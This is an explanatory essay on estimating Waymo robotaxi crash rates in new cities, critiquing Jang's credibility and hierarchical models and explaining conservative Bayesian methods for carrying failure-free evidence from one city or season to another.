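Companies must report crashes involving automated vehicles to NHTSA under a rule called the Standing General Order. From these reports, Jang counted 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026 in which the automated system was driving. The reports contain no mileage, so Jang estimated it from Waymo's published totals.

| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles |
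|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.62 | 2.90 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.37 | 6.98 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.72 | 7.23 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.29 | 10.15 |
| All four | 648 | 116.0 | 5.59 |

Austin's crash rate is 3.5 times Phoenix's, even though about 99% of all crashes involved the same software version. An insurer who applied the average rate of 5.59 to a fifth city would be off by a factor of nearly two if that city resembled Phoenix or Austin.

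### How much a city's own record should count

Austin's rate rests on only 74 crashes, so an insurer might hesitate to base Austin's price on it alone. Actuaries handle this with a credibility weight, Z, which is the share of an estimate that rests on a city's own record:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × overall rate

Z = w / (w + K)

Here w is the city's mileage, and K is how much results fluctuate within a city divided by how much the underlying rates differ between cities. K is large when a city's results fluctuate a lot from quarter to quarter, which gives its own record little weight, and small when the underlying rates differ a lot between cities. K is also the mileage at which a city's own record gets half the weight, about 56 million miles in Jang's data.

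For Austin, Z is 7.29 / (7.29 + 56), or 0.12, so its estimate is 0.12 × 10.15 + 0.88 × 5.59, or about 6.1. Phoenix has more than six times the mileage, so its Z is 0.46 and its estimate is 4.4, roughly midway between its own rate and the average.

A weight of 0.12 is surprisingly low for a city with 74 crashes. If chance in the number of crashes were the only uncertainty, the 95% confidence interval for Austin's true rate would be about 8.0 to 12.7, well above the estimate of 6.1. The weight is low because Jang measured how much crash rates varied within each city across combinations of software version and quarter, and they varied far more than chance would explain.

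Jang derives a second formula, which allows only for chance in the crash counts. It replaces w with the number of crashes and K with 1/τ², where τ is the spread of the cities' rates on a logarithmic scale. With τ at 0.38, the value from Jang's full model, Austin's weight would be 0.91. The first formula's lower weight makes sense if software updates and seasons move the crash rate that much, but it could also reflect poor mileage data for each version.

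### A model of cities, conditions and software

Credibility weights treat all cities alike, and they offer nothing but the overall average for a city with no record. Jang's full model adds information about each city. It assumes that crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual description of independent events that occur at a steady average rate. The expected number is the mileage times a rate λ, where

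log λ = β₀ + xβ + α + γ + δ

β₀ is a common starting level, and xβ adjusts it for six measured conditions: the share of main roads, the density of junctions, the share of junctions with signals, rain, fog and night driving. α covers everything else about the city, γ is the effect of the software version, and δ allows a version to do unusually well or badly in a particular city. Because the formula gives the logarithm of the rate, the effects multiply. An α of 0.1 raises a city's crash rate by about 10%.

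The model is hierarchical, meaning it treats the α values as draws from a common distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. This pulls the estimates for cities with few crashes towards the average, much as Z does. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because it lies between giving every city the same rate and estimating each city's rate separately.

Four cities are very few for estimating the effects of six conditions. The model starts with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each effect, and fitting it to the data only reduces the standard deviations to between 0.34 and 0.47. The data therefore provide little information about what makes a city dangerous for a robotaxi.

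Jang also had to choose a prior for the spread between cities. A standard prior produced forecasts that covered several orders of magnitude, so Jang used a narrower one. The width of the final intervals depends partly on that choice. Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to reduce this kind of dependence.

### Measuring how alike two cities are

Boston probably has more in common with San Francisco than with Phoenix, and a forecast for Boston should take that into account. Jang divided the four cities, plus Miami, Boston and Denver, into 5,239 hexagons about 460 metres across. Public data describe each hexagon's roads, junctions, population, land use and human crash record. A small neural network converts each description into 32 numbers. It is trained to give similar numbers to hexagons whose human crash rates are within 10% of each other, and dissimilar numbers to the rest.

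Averaging a city's hexagons gives a single point for the city. The similarity of two cities is then

S = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between their points and ℓ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. Identical cities score 1, and Jang set ℓ so that the median pair scores 0.5. Boston and San Francisco score 0.87, Miami and San Francisco 0.80, and Denver scores about 0.75 with both Austin and Phoenix.

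The model uses S as the correlation between two cities' α values. If San Francisco were the only city with data, the forecast of α for Boston would be 0.87 times San Francisco's α, and its standard deviation would be √(1 − 0.87²), or about half, of what it would be without any data. With data from several cities, the forecast is a weighted combination of their α values that also accounts for how similar those cities are to one another.

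In practice, the estimates of α are all close to zero: −0.02 for San Francisco, −0.01 for Phoenix, 0.09 for Los Angeles and 0.07 for Austin, each with a standard deviation of about 0.44. Taking 87% of San Francisco's α would lower Boston's forecast by less than 2%. The similarity scores also fit the crash rates badly. Phoenix and Austin have a similarity of 0.91, the highest that Jang reports for any pair, but one has the lowest crash rate of the four cities and the other has the highest.

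### Forecasts for Miami, Boston and Denver

Jang's forecasts, in crashes per million miles before any local driving, are:

| City | Most similar city with data | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.68 | 0.045–11.3 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 1.18 | 0.14–8.3 |
| Denver | Austin | 0.98 | 0.20–3.9 |

The intervals are very wide. The top of Miami's is about 250 times the bottom, and an interval that wide would be little help to an insurer setting a price.

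The medians are also oddly low. No city in the data had a rate below 2.9, and Boston's closest match had 6.98. The reason may be that the formula for a new city in the study's appendix, λ = exp(β₀ + xβ + α), leaves out γ, the effect of the software version.

That effect is large, with a γ of 1.81 for the dominant version, which is version 10 of Waymo's fifth-generation system. β₀ is only 0.02, so the starting rate without γ is exp(0.02), or about 1.0, which is close to all three forecasts. Adding γ raises the rate to exp(1.83), or about 6.2, which is close to the observed average of 5.59. If Waymo launched with the dominant version, the forecast medians should be about six times as high, at roughly 4.2 for Miami, 7.2 for Boston and 6.0 for Denver.

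Leaving γ out might be reasonable in a forecast for an unknown future version, but the forecast would then need extra uncertainty about that version, which the formula doesn't include.

Correcting the intervals would require rerunning the model. The data determine the sum of β₀ and γ better than either term separately, so much of the uncertainty should cancel when both are included. The standard deviation of β₀ alone, 0.75, is enough to produce an interval as wide as Denver's. A corrected forecast would probably be higher and more precise.

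The size of γ is suspicious because the estimates imply that version 10 crashes about 14 times as often as version 9 of the same system. Waymo publishes its mileage by city, and Jang does not explain how the miles were divided between versions. If the calculation gave the rarer versions too many miles, they would look much safer than they are, and the dominant version would look worse by comparison. The same mistake would exaggerate the fluctuation within each city and help explain Austin's low credibility weight.

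Jang also calculates how a first million miles would change each forecast. In Denver, the median would fall to 0.65 after no crashes and rise to 1.76 after three. Miami's median would move further, to 0.30 or 2.13, because its original forecast is less certain. If the true rate is near 6 per million miles, though, there would be roughly six crashes in the first million miles, and the low forecasts would soon look wrong.

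### Leaving out one city at a time

To test the method, Jang removed each city in turn, fitted the models to the other three and calculated the probability they assigned to the missing city's crash count. The score is the logarithm of that probability, so scores closer to zero are better.

A single pool, with the same rate for every city, scored −133.2 in total. Partial pooling without a similarity measure scored −28.2. Adding a similarity measure based on human crash rates, the raw city features or the neural network's output gave scores between −29.6 and −30.2. The order of these four partial-pooling models changed when Jang reran the calculation with different random numbers, so none is clearly best.

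Phoenix contributes most to the single pool's poor score. The other three cities together had 7.4 crashes per million miles. At that rate, Phoenix would have had about 345 crashes, but it had only 134. The partial-pooling models did better largely because their forecasts covered a wider range and so gave some probability to a count as low as 134. In the abstract, Jang describes this as beating "no pooling", but the model that did worse pools all the data. The test is good evidence that one rate does not fit all four cities, but much weaker evidence that partial pooling can predict whether a new city will have a crash rate above or below average.

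Jang then used simulations to estimate how many cities are needed to distinguish the similarity measures. With four cities, the neural network's measure showed no advantage over ignoring similarity in about a quarter of simulated tests, even though the simulation assumed the measure was exactly right. With about twelve cities and 40 crashes in each, it would outperform the raw city features in 80% of tests. A real measure would be only partly right, so more than twelve cities would probably be needed. Waymo was operating in 11 American cities in spring 2026, so the number of cities may soon be less of an obstacle than the lack of mileage figures for most of them.

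### The miles behind the rates

Jang split the 116 million miles among the cities according to each city's share of all Waymo's miles up to December 2025. This assigns too many miles to Phoenix, which had a large share of the early driving, and too few to Los Angeles and Austin, where the service had recently grown fast.

Published totals allow a better split. EVMagz gives Waymo's mileage in each city as of June 2025, and Waymo has published figures for December 2025 and June 2026. Subtracting each total from the next gives the miles driven in each half-year. If two-thirds of the miles from the first half of 2026 came before the end of April, the rates become:

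| City | Jang's miles (millions) | Jang's rate | Recalculated miles (millions) | Recalculated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 37.9 | 3.5 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 42.9 | 5.9 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 40.9 | 4.5 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 14.4 | 5.1 |

Austin's rate falls by half and is no longer the highest. The highest rate is now 1.7 times the lowest, down from 3.5 times. Much of the difference between cities that the model is meant to explain therefore seems to come from the mileage estimate.

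The recalculated figures are approximate because they depend on how quickly mileage grew during the spring and exactly when in June the crash count began. Errors in these assumptions would change the rates by several per cent, far too little to restore the original pattern. Jang checked how the overall rate would change if the total were anywhere from 100 to 130 million miles, but changing the total moves all four rates together, so the check could not reveal an error in how the miles were split.

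This is fairly good news for anyone launching in a fifth city, because the average crash rate in the known cities is a better guide to the rate in the next when rates differ less between cities.

### What counts as a crash

A reported crash may be minor, and the robotaxi may not be at fault. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of the crashes Waymo has reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined 2,450 incidents from all robotaxi operators and classed only about a quarter as serious enough that a reasonable person would, or might, report them to the police. In the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles ran into the automated vehicle about eight times as often as it ran into them, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common.

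The reporting rules have changed too. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, companies once had to report a car that scraped its underside on the way into a car park. Waymo (2025) notes that an amendment that took effect after 16 June 2025 brought the damage threshold closer to the one for human drivers. Jang's crash count begins in June 2025, so most of it falls under the new rule and it isn't directly comparable with older counts.

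In his pricing study, Jang acknowledges that an insurer would need data on claims instead. Waymo had 11 liability claims in an earlier 25.3 million miles, or 0.43 per million, which is less than a tenth of the reported crash rate. The difference between crashes and liability claims also affects how well a rate carries over to a new city. If most crashes happen because someone else hits the robotaxi, the crash rate depends heavily on how local people drive, so the same car could have more crashes in Miami without driving any worse.

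### Matching the human benchmark

Whether six crashes per million miles is a good record depends on how often human drivers would have crashed on the same streets at the same hours. *RAVE Checklist*, by Scanlon, Teoh and their co-authors, gives fifteen recommendations for comparing automated vehicles with human drivers. The recommendations include counting the same kinds of crash for both and accounting for place, road type and operating conditions, as Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*.

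The city, the type of road and the time of day can each change the predicted crash rate considerably. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that drivers on surface streets in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as those in Boston. Across 50 urban areas, surface streets have 2.3 times the fatal crash rate of freeways. Between midnight and 4 a.m. on weekends, human crash rates are 2.5 to 6 times the average. Those hours account for 1.5% of human driving but about four times that share of Waymo's, because it carries people home from bars and restaurants.

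Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, describe how Waymo adjusts for place. They divide each city into areas of a little over one square kilometre and calculate

benchmark = Σ m(s) × h(s) / Σ m(s)

where m(s) is Waymo's mileage in area s and h(s) is the human crash rate there. This is the same reweighting as in the two-city example, applied to human drivers instead of the car. The result is the crash rate people would have if they drove in the same places as Waymo.

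In San Francisco, the adjustment raised the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, because Waymo drives more in the busy north-east of the city. A robotaxi with a rate of 6.5 would look 11% worse than human drivers before the adjustment and 20% better after it. The adjustment was smaller in Phoenix (14%) and Los Angeles (21%). Adjusting San Francisco's rate for time of day instead of location raised it by 7%. Chen and colleagues could not combine the two adjustments, because their hourly data on human mileage did not include location.

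Waymo's employees devised this method, and it usually makes Waymo look better, but it can also make Waymo look worse. Waymo's first 100,000 miles in San Francisco were mostly in the quieter Sunset district, and for those miles the adjustment lowered the human benchmark. Waymo publishes the mileage and crash counts for each area, so other researchers can check the calculation.

A benchmark for one city can still be wrong for another. Waymo notes that its main cities have no appreciable snow, so neither its own crash data nor the human benchmark includes driving in snow. A benchmark for Denver would need human crash rates in snow and an estimate of how much people drive in it.

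### Waymo's record by city

The latest figures from Waymo cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The crash rates below count crashes in which anyone reported an injury, regardless of who was at fault, per million miles:

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo's rate | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
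| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo also had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the benchmark. It does not yet report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

Austin has the lowest injury crash rate here, although it had the highest crash rate in Jang's original table. Waymo's rates also vary much less between cities than the human ones, by a factor of 1.7 compared with 3.4, and the two rankings of cities barely match. Los Angeles, for example, has Waymo's highest rate but one of the lowest human rates. Jang's similarity measure was trained on human crashes, and these cities give little support to predicting a robotaxi's crash rate from them, though five cities are too few to settle the matter.

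The injury reduction is partly due to empty cars. About half of driverless crashes involve a robotaxi with no one inside, according to Jang's study of crash types, so there are fewer people to hurt. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 14% of those with an empty car and 44% of those with an occupied one. Empty cars can't account for the whole reduction, since Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and Waymo says its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

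IIHS independently reached a similar conclusion but found larger differences between cities. Collision Repair Mag reports that IIHS researchers found 64 police-reportable Waymo crashes in almost 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The reduction was much larger in Phoenix (76%) and Los Angeles (71%) than in San Francisco (35%), and in Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% above the human rate. The Austin result means very little because it covers only about 555,000 miles, a distance that would produce about two crashes at the average human rate in the study.

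San Francisco's 35% is harder to reconcile with the 90% in Waymo's table. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of crash. California's crash database is also missing many of human drivers' no-injury crashes, as Chen and colleagues point out. The missing data would make human drivers look safer in a count of all police-reportable crashes, but it can only be part of the explanation, since it affects Los Angeles too.

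Atlanta provides a small test of how well crash rates in some cities predict the rate in another. Through December 2025, Waymo's figures covered only the other four cities, which averaged 0.71 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, Atlanta's 8.6 million miles would produce about six injury crashes, and Atlanta's published rate implies seven. This simple forecast was close, but seven crashes are consistent with any true rate from about 0.3 to 1.7 per million miles. Even a good forecast of the average rate would reveal little about rare hazards, such as the flooding that led to Waymo's San Antonio recall.

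Waymo's tables do not yet include Miami or Denver, so nobody can check Jang's forecasts for them. Jang found some Miami crashes in the federal reports but had no reliable mileage to divide them by. Two million driverless miles in Miami would probably be enough to show whether the missing software effect matters. Over that distance, the published median implies one or two reported crashes, and the corrected median implies about eight.

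## Claiming safety in a new city from failure-free miles in an old one

Seven injury crashes were enough to estimate a rough crash rate for Atlanta, but deaths are far rarer. In 2013, there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, robotaxis would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. Waymo's whole fleet had not quite driven that far by June 2026, and its mileage in any single city was far lower.

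A company that wants to make this claim about a new city therefore has to use evidence from an old one. Credibility weights can't help when no city has recorded a death, because every rate they combine is zero. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method based on conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) for failure-free records.

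### Why the prior decides the answer

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before testing. The assessor multiplies each probability by the chance that a car with that failure rate would have produced the observed record, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a car drives 69 million miles without a death. A car as dangerous as the average human driver would do this 47% of the time, and a car a hundred times safer would do it 99% of the time. The record therefore only about doubles the odds in favour of the safer car. From this same evidence, an assessor who began with odds of 9 to 1 in its favour ends with 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, while one who began with 1 to 9 ends with about 1 to 4.

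Data soon outweigh such differences when failures are common, but not when they are very rare, so a prior chosen for mathematical convenience can strongly influence the conclusion. For example, Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, ask how many demands software must handle without failure before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the answer is 4,602.

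They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and allow any prior that matches them. Under the worst of these priors, the requirement rises to 46,861 demands. The smaller number depended on details of the prior's shape that an assessor would struggle to defend.

### The worst prior for one city

CBI asks the assessor only for beliefs that they can support with evidence. For a single city, Zhao and colleagues use three quantities:

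- ε is the engineering goal, the failure rate that the developers try to achieve. In the example it is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, a hundred times better than human drivers.
- θ is the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that the car meets this goal. It might come from simulation or from checks on a simple safety monitor that can stop the car.
- p_l is a floor of 10⁻¹⁵. Even with perfect software, a tyre or an engine can fail on a motorway.

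Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs. CBI finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim that the rate is at most p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

With θ = 0.9, every admissible prior puts 90% of its probability at or below ε. A clean record favours very low rates, so the most pessimistic place for that 90% is at ε itself. The other 10% lies above ε. Any of it between ε and p would help the claim, so the worst prior puts all of it above p. A car far above p would probably have killed someone already, which would count against it, so the possibility that survives a clean record best is a car just above p. The worst prior therefore has only two points, and after n clean miles it gives:

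confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Confidence reaches 95% after 69 million failure-free miles with θ = 0.9, and after 476 million with θ = 0.1, well above the 275 million from the rule of three. No number of failure-free miles supports a limit below ε, because the assessor stated no belief about how likely rates below ε are.

Salako and Muhammad explain that the constraints express the assessor's beliefs, and that the two-point prior is only the prior consistent with them that is least favorable to the claim. The assessor doesn't need to believe that the failure rate is one of two exact numbers. The two-point prior is also the worst case only for this question, and a different prior gives the highest expected death rate. Zhao and colleagues show that using the worst prior for one question to answer another produces optimistic results.

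By the same theorem, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Under what is now the worst prior, any car meeting the goal would be nearly perfect, with a rate of 10⁻¹⁵, so a death is strong evidence that this car does not meet it.

### From city A to city B

Now suppose the car has driven n_A miles in city A without a death, and its owner wants to make the claim about city B. X is the unknown death rate in A and Y the unknown rate in B. Zhao and colleagues keep the beliefs about A and add the no-worse-than assumption, which is that Y ≤ X with probability φ. After n_B clean miles in B, the lowest admissible confidence that Y is at most p is:

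confidence = G / (G + D + S)

G = (θ + φ − 1) × (1 − ε)^(n_A + n_B)

D = (1 − θ) × (1 − p)^(n_A + n_B)

S = (1 − φ) × (1 − p_l)^(n_A) × (1 − p)^(n_B)

The worst prior this time puts all its probability on three points. G is a car that just meets the goal in both cities, D is a car slightly too dangerous in both, and S is a car that is nearly perfect in A but slightly too dangerous in B. G has a prior probability of only θ + φ − 1, because in the worst case the doubt about the car and the doubt about the city do not overlap. If φ is at most 1 − θ, G has zero probability and the confidence is zero.

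With 69 million clean miles in A and θ = 0.9, the results are:

| φ | Prior probability of G | Of D | Of S | Confidence before driving in B | Clean miles needed in B for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 95% | none |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 94% | 19 million |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 74% | 177 million |

When φ is 1, a mile in A counts as much as a mile in B. Lowering φ from 1 to 0.99, one percentage point of doubt, adds 19 million miles to the requirement. For φ = 0.8, Zhao and colleagues give the requirement as around 170 million miles, while their formula gives 177 million.

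Even a small doubt about whether safety in A carries over to B matters a lot, because driving in A cannot remove it. Failure-free miles in A are evidence against the car being dangerous in both cities, but a car that is safe in A and dangerous in B would have the same record. Only driving in B can provide evidence against that possibility.

### When more clean miles in A raise the requirement

Counterintuitively, driving more clean miles in A can increase the number required in B. At φ = 0.8, the requirement in B falls to about 161 million miles once the car has driven 358 million in A. It then rises, reaching about 258 million after 10 billion clean miles in A. Zhao and colleagues call this a "too good to be true" case.

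The rise occurs because the failure-free record favours S over G. A car that just meets the goal (G) would complete 10 billion miles without a death only about 34% of the time, while a nearly perfect car (S) would almost always do so. The record therefore triples the odds of S relative to G. In the worst prior, the car that is nearly perfect in A is too dangerous in B, so evidence of near-perfection in A lowers the guaranteed confidence in B.

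The formula gives only a lower bound, so it does not show that safe driving in one city is evidence against safety in another. An assessor with fuller beliefs would probably become more confident. The effect also matters little in practice at these failure rates. At φ = 0.99, about 93 million failure-free miles in A remove the need for any driving in B, and the need does not return until about 14 billion miles.

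But the effect reveals a gap in the stated beliefs, which allow a car to be ten million times as dangerous in B as in A. The rise would disappear if the assessor could rule out the car being more than a hundred times as dangerous in B. Leaving out some of the miles from A would not be a legitimate fix, because the resulting bound would be for a smaller record than the assessor has.

### Why not start from scratch?

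At φ = 0.8, the car needs more failure-free miles in B than it originally needed in A, even though it arrives with a good record and a favourable comparison between the cities. An assessor might reasonably ask why they shouldn't ignore A and assess B from scratch. Zhao and colleagues reply that discarding knowledge may be unwise, though comparing the two results can be informative. They add that the assessment of A benefited from 90% confidence in the engineering goal, whereas the assessment of B relies only on the weaker belief that B is no worse than A.

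At φ = 0.8, the stated beliefs guarantee only 70% confidence that the car meets the goal in B. An assessor with that confidence but no record from A would need 194 million failure-free miles in B. The record of 69 million miles in A reduces this by 17 million, to 177 million. At φ = 0.99, the same record removes 60 million of the 79 million miles otherwise needed.

Starting from scratch requires fewer failure-free miles only if the assessor has separate grounds for 90% confidence in B, such as successful tests of the safety monitor on B's streets. An assessor with such grounds should state this belief as well as φ, because adding a belief can't make the calculated worst case worse.

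### What "no worse" requires

Zhao and colleagues describe φ as high confidence that road conditions in the two cities are similar and that the move should not harm safety. But similarity alone does not justify a high φ, because either of two similar cities could be slightly more dangerous. An assessor who knows only that the cities are similar should set φ at about 0.5. The theorem then requires 303 million miles in B, more than the rule of three requires without any prior beliefs.

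Setting φ to 0.8 or 0.99 requires evidence that B is easier for the car. The rainier city B in the earlier two-city example would not justify such a value. Crash rates in real cities also give little reason to assume that B is easier. If Phoenix is city A, only Austin among the other four cities in Waymo's table has a lower rate of injury crashes.

The claim that B is at most twice as dangerous as A would often be easier to defend. The theorem would need reworking, mainly because a car just over the risk limit in B might be only half as dangerous in A. Each clean mile in A would then be about half as strong as evidence that the car is within the limit in B. That loss seems acceptable if the assessor can support the new assumption.

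### From winter to summer

In August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied the same approach to a change of season within one city. In their example, a car with a failure-free record from autumn and winter will operate in spring and summer. Adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer. On that basis, they set φ to 0.9.

They also state 80% confidence, for each season separately, that the car meets a goal of one failure in 10,000 scenarios. The claim is that it fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. They report that, with 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence in this claim rises from 0.844 with no winter scenarios to about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios, then levels off. They estimate that those 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

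The confidence figures appear to be too high, and the paper omits the proof. With no winter record, the one-city theorem applies directly to summer, and 200 clean scenarios raise 80% confidence to only 0.827. The following prior satisfies all the stated beliefs and gives a lower figure for the full record too:

| Car | Prior probability |
|---|---|
| Just meets the goal in both seasons | 0.7 |
| Slightly too dangerous in both seasons | 0.1 |
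| Perfect in winter, slightly too dangerous in summer | 0.1 |
| Always fails in winter, just meets the goal in summer | 0.1 |

The prior in the last row is absurd, but it is consistent with the stated beliefs. With 1,000 clean winter scenarios and 200 clean summer ones, it gives a confidence of 0.847, so the guaranteed value cannot be 0.899. Adding winter scenarios never raises that confidence above about 0.858.

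The published rate at which old evidence replaces new is closer to what this prior implies. Without a winter record, the car would need about 1,730 clean summer scenarios to reach 95% confidence. With 1,000 winter scenarios it would need about 1,570, so the winter record replaces only about 160 summer scenarios.

### Do fewer adverse scenarios make summer safer?

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give no formula for getting from 14% and 9% to φ = 0.9, so that value is a judgement. Suppose the car fails in 5 × 10⁻⁴ of adverse scenarios and 5 × 10⁻⁵ of ordinary ones in both seasons. Its overall failure rate is then 1.13 × 10⁻⁴ in winter and 9.05 × 10⁻⁵ in summer, about 20% lower. If those assumptions were certain, φ would be 1.

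As in the two-city example, the conclusion depends on failure rates within each condition staying the same and on the list of conditions being complete. If the failure rate in adverse scenarios is 50% higher in summer, summer's advantage disappears. Or suppose 1% of summer scenarios involve something missing from the list, such as crowds leaving an outdoor festival, and the car fails in one in 400 of them. Summer is then more dangerous than winter, even though it still has fewer adverse scenarios.

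This is a realistic concern. Waymo's cars had trouble with floodwater in San Antonio in April and in Atlanta in May, both months in the supposedly easier half of the year. Counting rainy or dark scenarios would not have revealed that risk.

Better weather statistics would make the 14% and 9% more precise but would not address either problem. An assessor could learn more by testing the car in summer's adverse scenarios and comparing its failure rate there with the winter rate. Measuring how well a set of test scenarios represents the new conditions would also help, but it would not reveal a change in how often the car fails in those scenarios.

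### Logs that omit the type of failure

Zhao and colleagues' two-city theorem covers only failure-free records. Most real logs contain some failures and may give little detail about them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that checks a car's planned movements and either allows each one or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous movement (a miss). They compare assessors who know which kind of failure occurred with assessors who know only that the monitor failed.

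With no failures, an assessor with a detailed log and one with a less detailed log get the same result. After one failure, the assessor with the less detailed log can be more confident. Suppose the assessors' beliefs allow for a monitor that meets the goal and fails only by raising false alarms, never by missing a danger. The worst prior consistent with those beliefs assumes that all monitors that meet the goal are of this kind. If the detailed log records a miss, confidence that the monitor meets the goal then drops to zero, and no amount of later success can restore it.

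If the log records only "failure", the entry could be a false alarm from a good monitor, so confidence recovers after enough further successes. The event and the prior beliefs are the same as with a more detailed log, and the higher confidence comes entirely from the missing detail.

The gap is smaller, but can still be large, if the assessor can argue that even a good monitor sometimes makes each kind of error. In one example, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows the type of failure then needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain the same confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who doesn't know the type.

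CBI guarantees the lowest confidence only for the record and failure model it is given. If the record is less detailed, its worst case may be more favourable than the worst case for what actually happened. To address this, Salako and Muhammad calculate the bound for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest. Two unexplained failures, for example, could be two false alarms, two misses, or one of each.

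Missing detail in a log matters even more when the environment changes. A Waymo that stopped in front of shallow water on Oak Street and one that drove into deep water in San Antonio might both be logged as flood failures. In a city with more deep floods, the second kind of failure becomes more common and much more important. If the log doesn't record the weather, an analyst can't reweight its data for a city with more rain. Salako and Muhammad warn that their results apply only between significant changes to the software or its environment.

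Some details are difficult to record, such as whether a monitor's intervention was necessary. Analysts can usually see whether a movement was safe if the monitor allowed it. But if the monitor intervened and nothing bad happened, they have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and their answer depends on the simulation they use.

### Starting with a small fleet

Even with borrowed evidence, proving a very low death rate before launch may be impossible. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, suggest a more modest claim, such as a 90% chance that a fleet will get through its next year without an accident. In what they call confidence bootstrapping, a company starts with a few cars, and each period of safe operation justifies running for longer or with more cars. The confidence horizon is the amount of future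 driving the fleet can do while the risk stays below an accepted level.

A simplified case shows how the next stage of driving can lengthen as accident-free driving accumulates. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the cars' accident rate is low enough to treat as zero, but has no idea how high it is otherwise. Before any driving, the chance of an accident in the first stage could be as high as 10%. After some accident-free driving, a very dangerous car would probably have had an accident already, and a car with only a slight defect would probably get through the next stage, so the worst case is an accident rate between those two. If the company accepts a 1% chance of an accident, the next stage can be about 29% as long as all the accident-free driving so far.

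A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, covers 5 million miles in its first year. If that year is failure-free, the horizon is about 1.45 million miles, which the same fleet would cover in three and a half months. Doubling the fleet after that year would halve the time. After four failure-free years with 100 cars, the horizon would be about 14 months. Bishop and colleagues explain that a company can therefore limit its risk by controlling how quickly the fleet grows.

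The first stage carries the most risk relative to its length, and a strong safety claim reduces that risk less than one might expect. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives an example in which the assessor is 99% confident in a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁹, but the probability could be as high as 10⁻³ if the claim is wrong. This bounds the risk of the first use at about 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the claimed figure. Halving the 1% doubt would almost halve the bound, while strengthening the claim to 10⁻¹⁰ would hardly change it.

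In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) accept that some of this uncertainty will remain at launch. They argue that the risk may still be tolerable if the expected level of safety is acceptable and feedback from the road quickly reduces the uncertainty. This makes sense for problems that appear often, but less so for rare ones such as floods, which may not occur during a few months of driving.

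Bootstrapping also assumes that the next stage resembles the previous ones. That may be roughly true when a company adds cars in Phoenix, but if it expands to Boston, it needs the no-worse-than assumption again, and any doubt about that assumption adds to the risk of the first stage there. A small initial fleet in each new city is therefore a sensible precaution, even for a company with a long record elsewhere.

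### Failures that cluster and rates that change

All the mileage figures above depend on the assumption that every mile in a city carries the same risk, independently of the miles before it. This is clearly an approximation, since one storm can stall many robotaxis at once. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allow the assessor to doubt independence. Their model adds the probability that one failure immediately follows another, and the assessor states how likely it is that failures cluster. They find that ignoring doubt about independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

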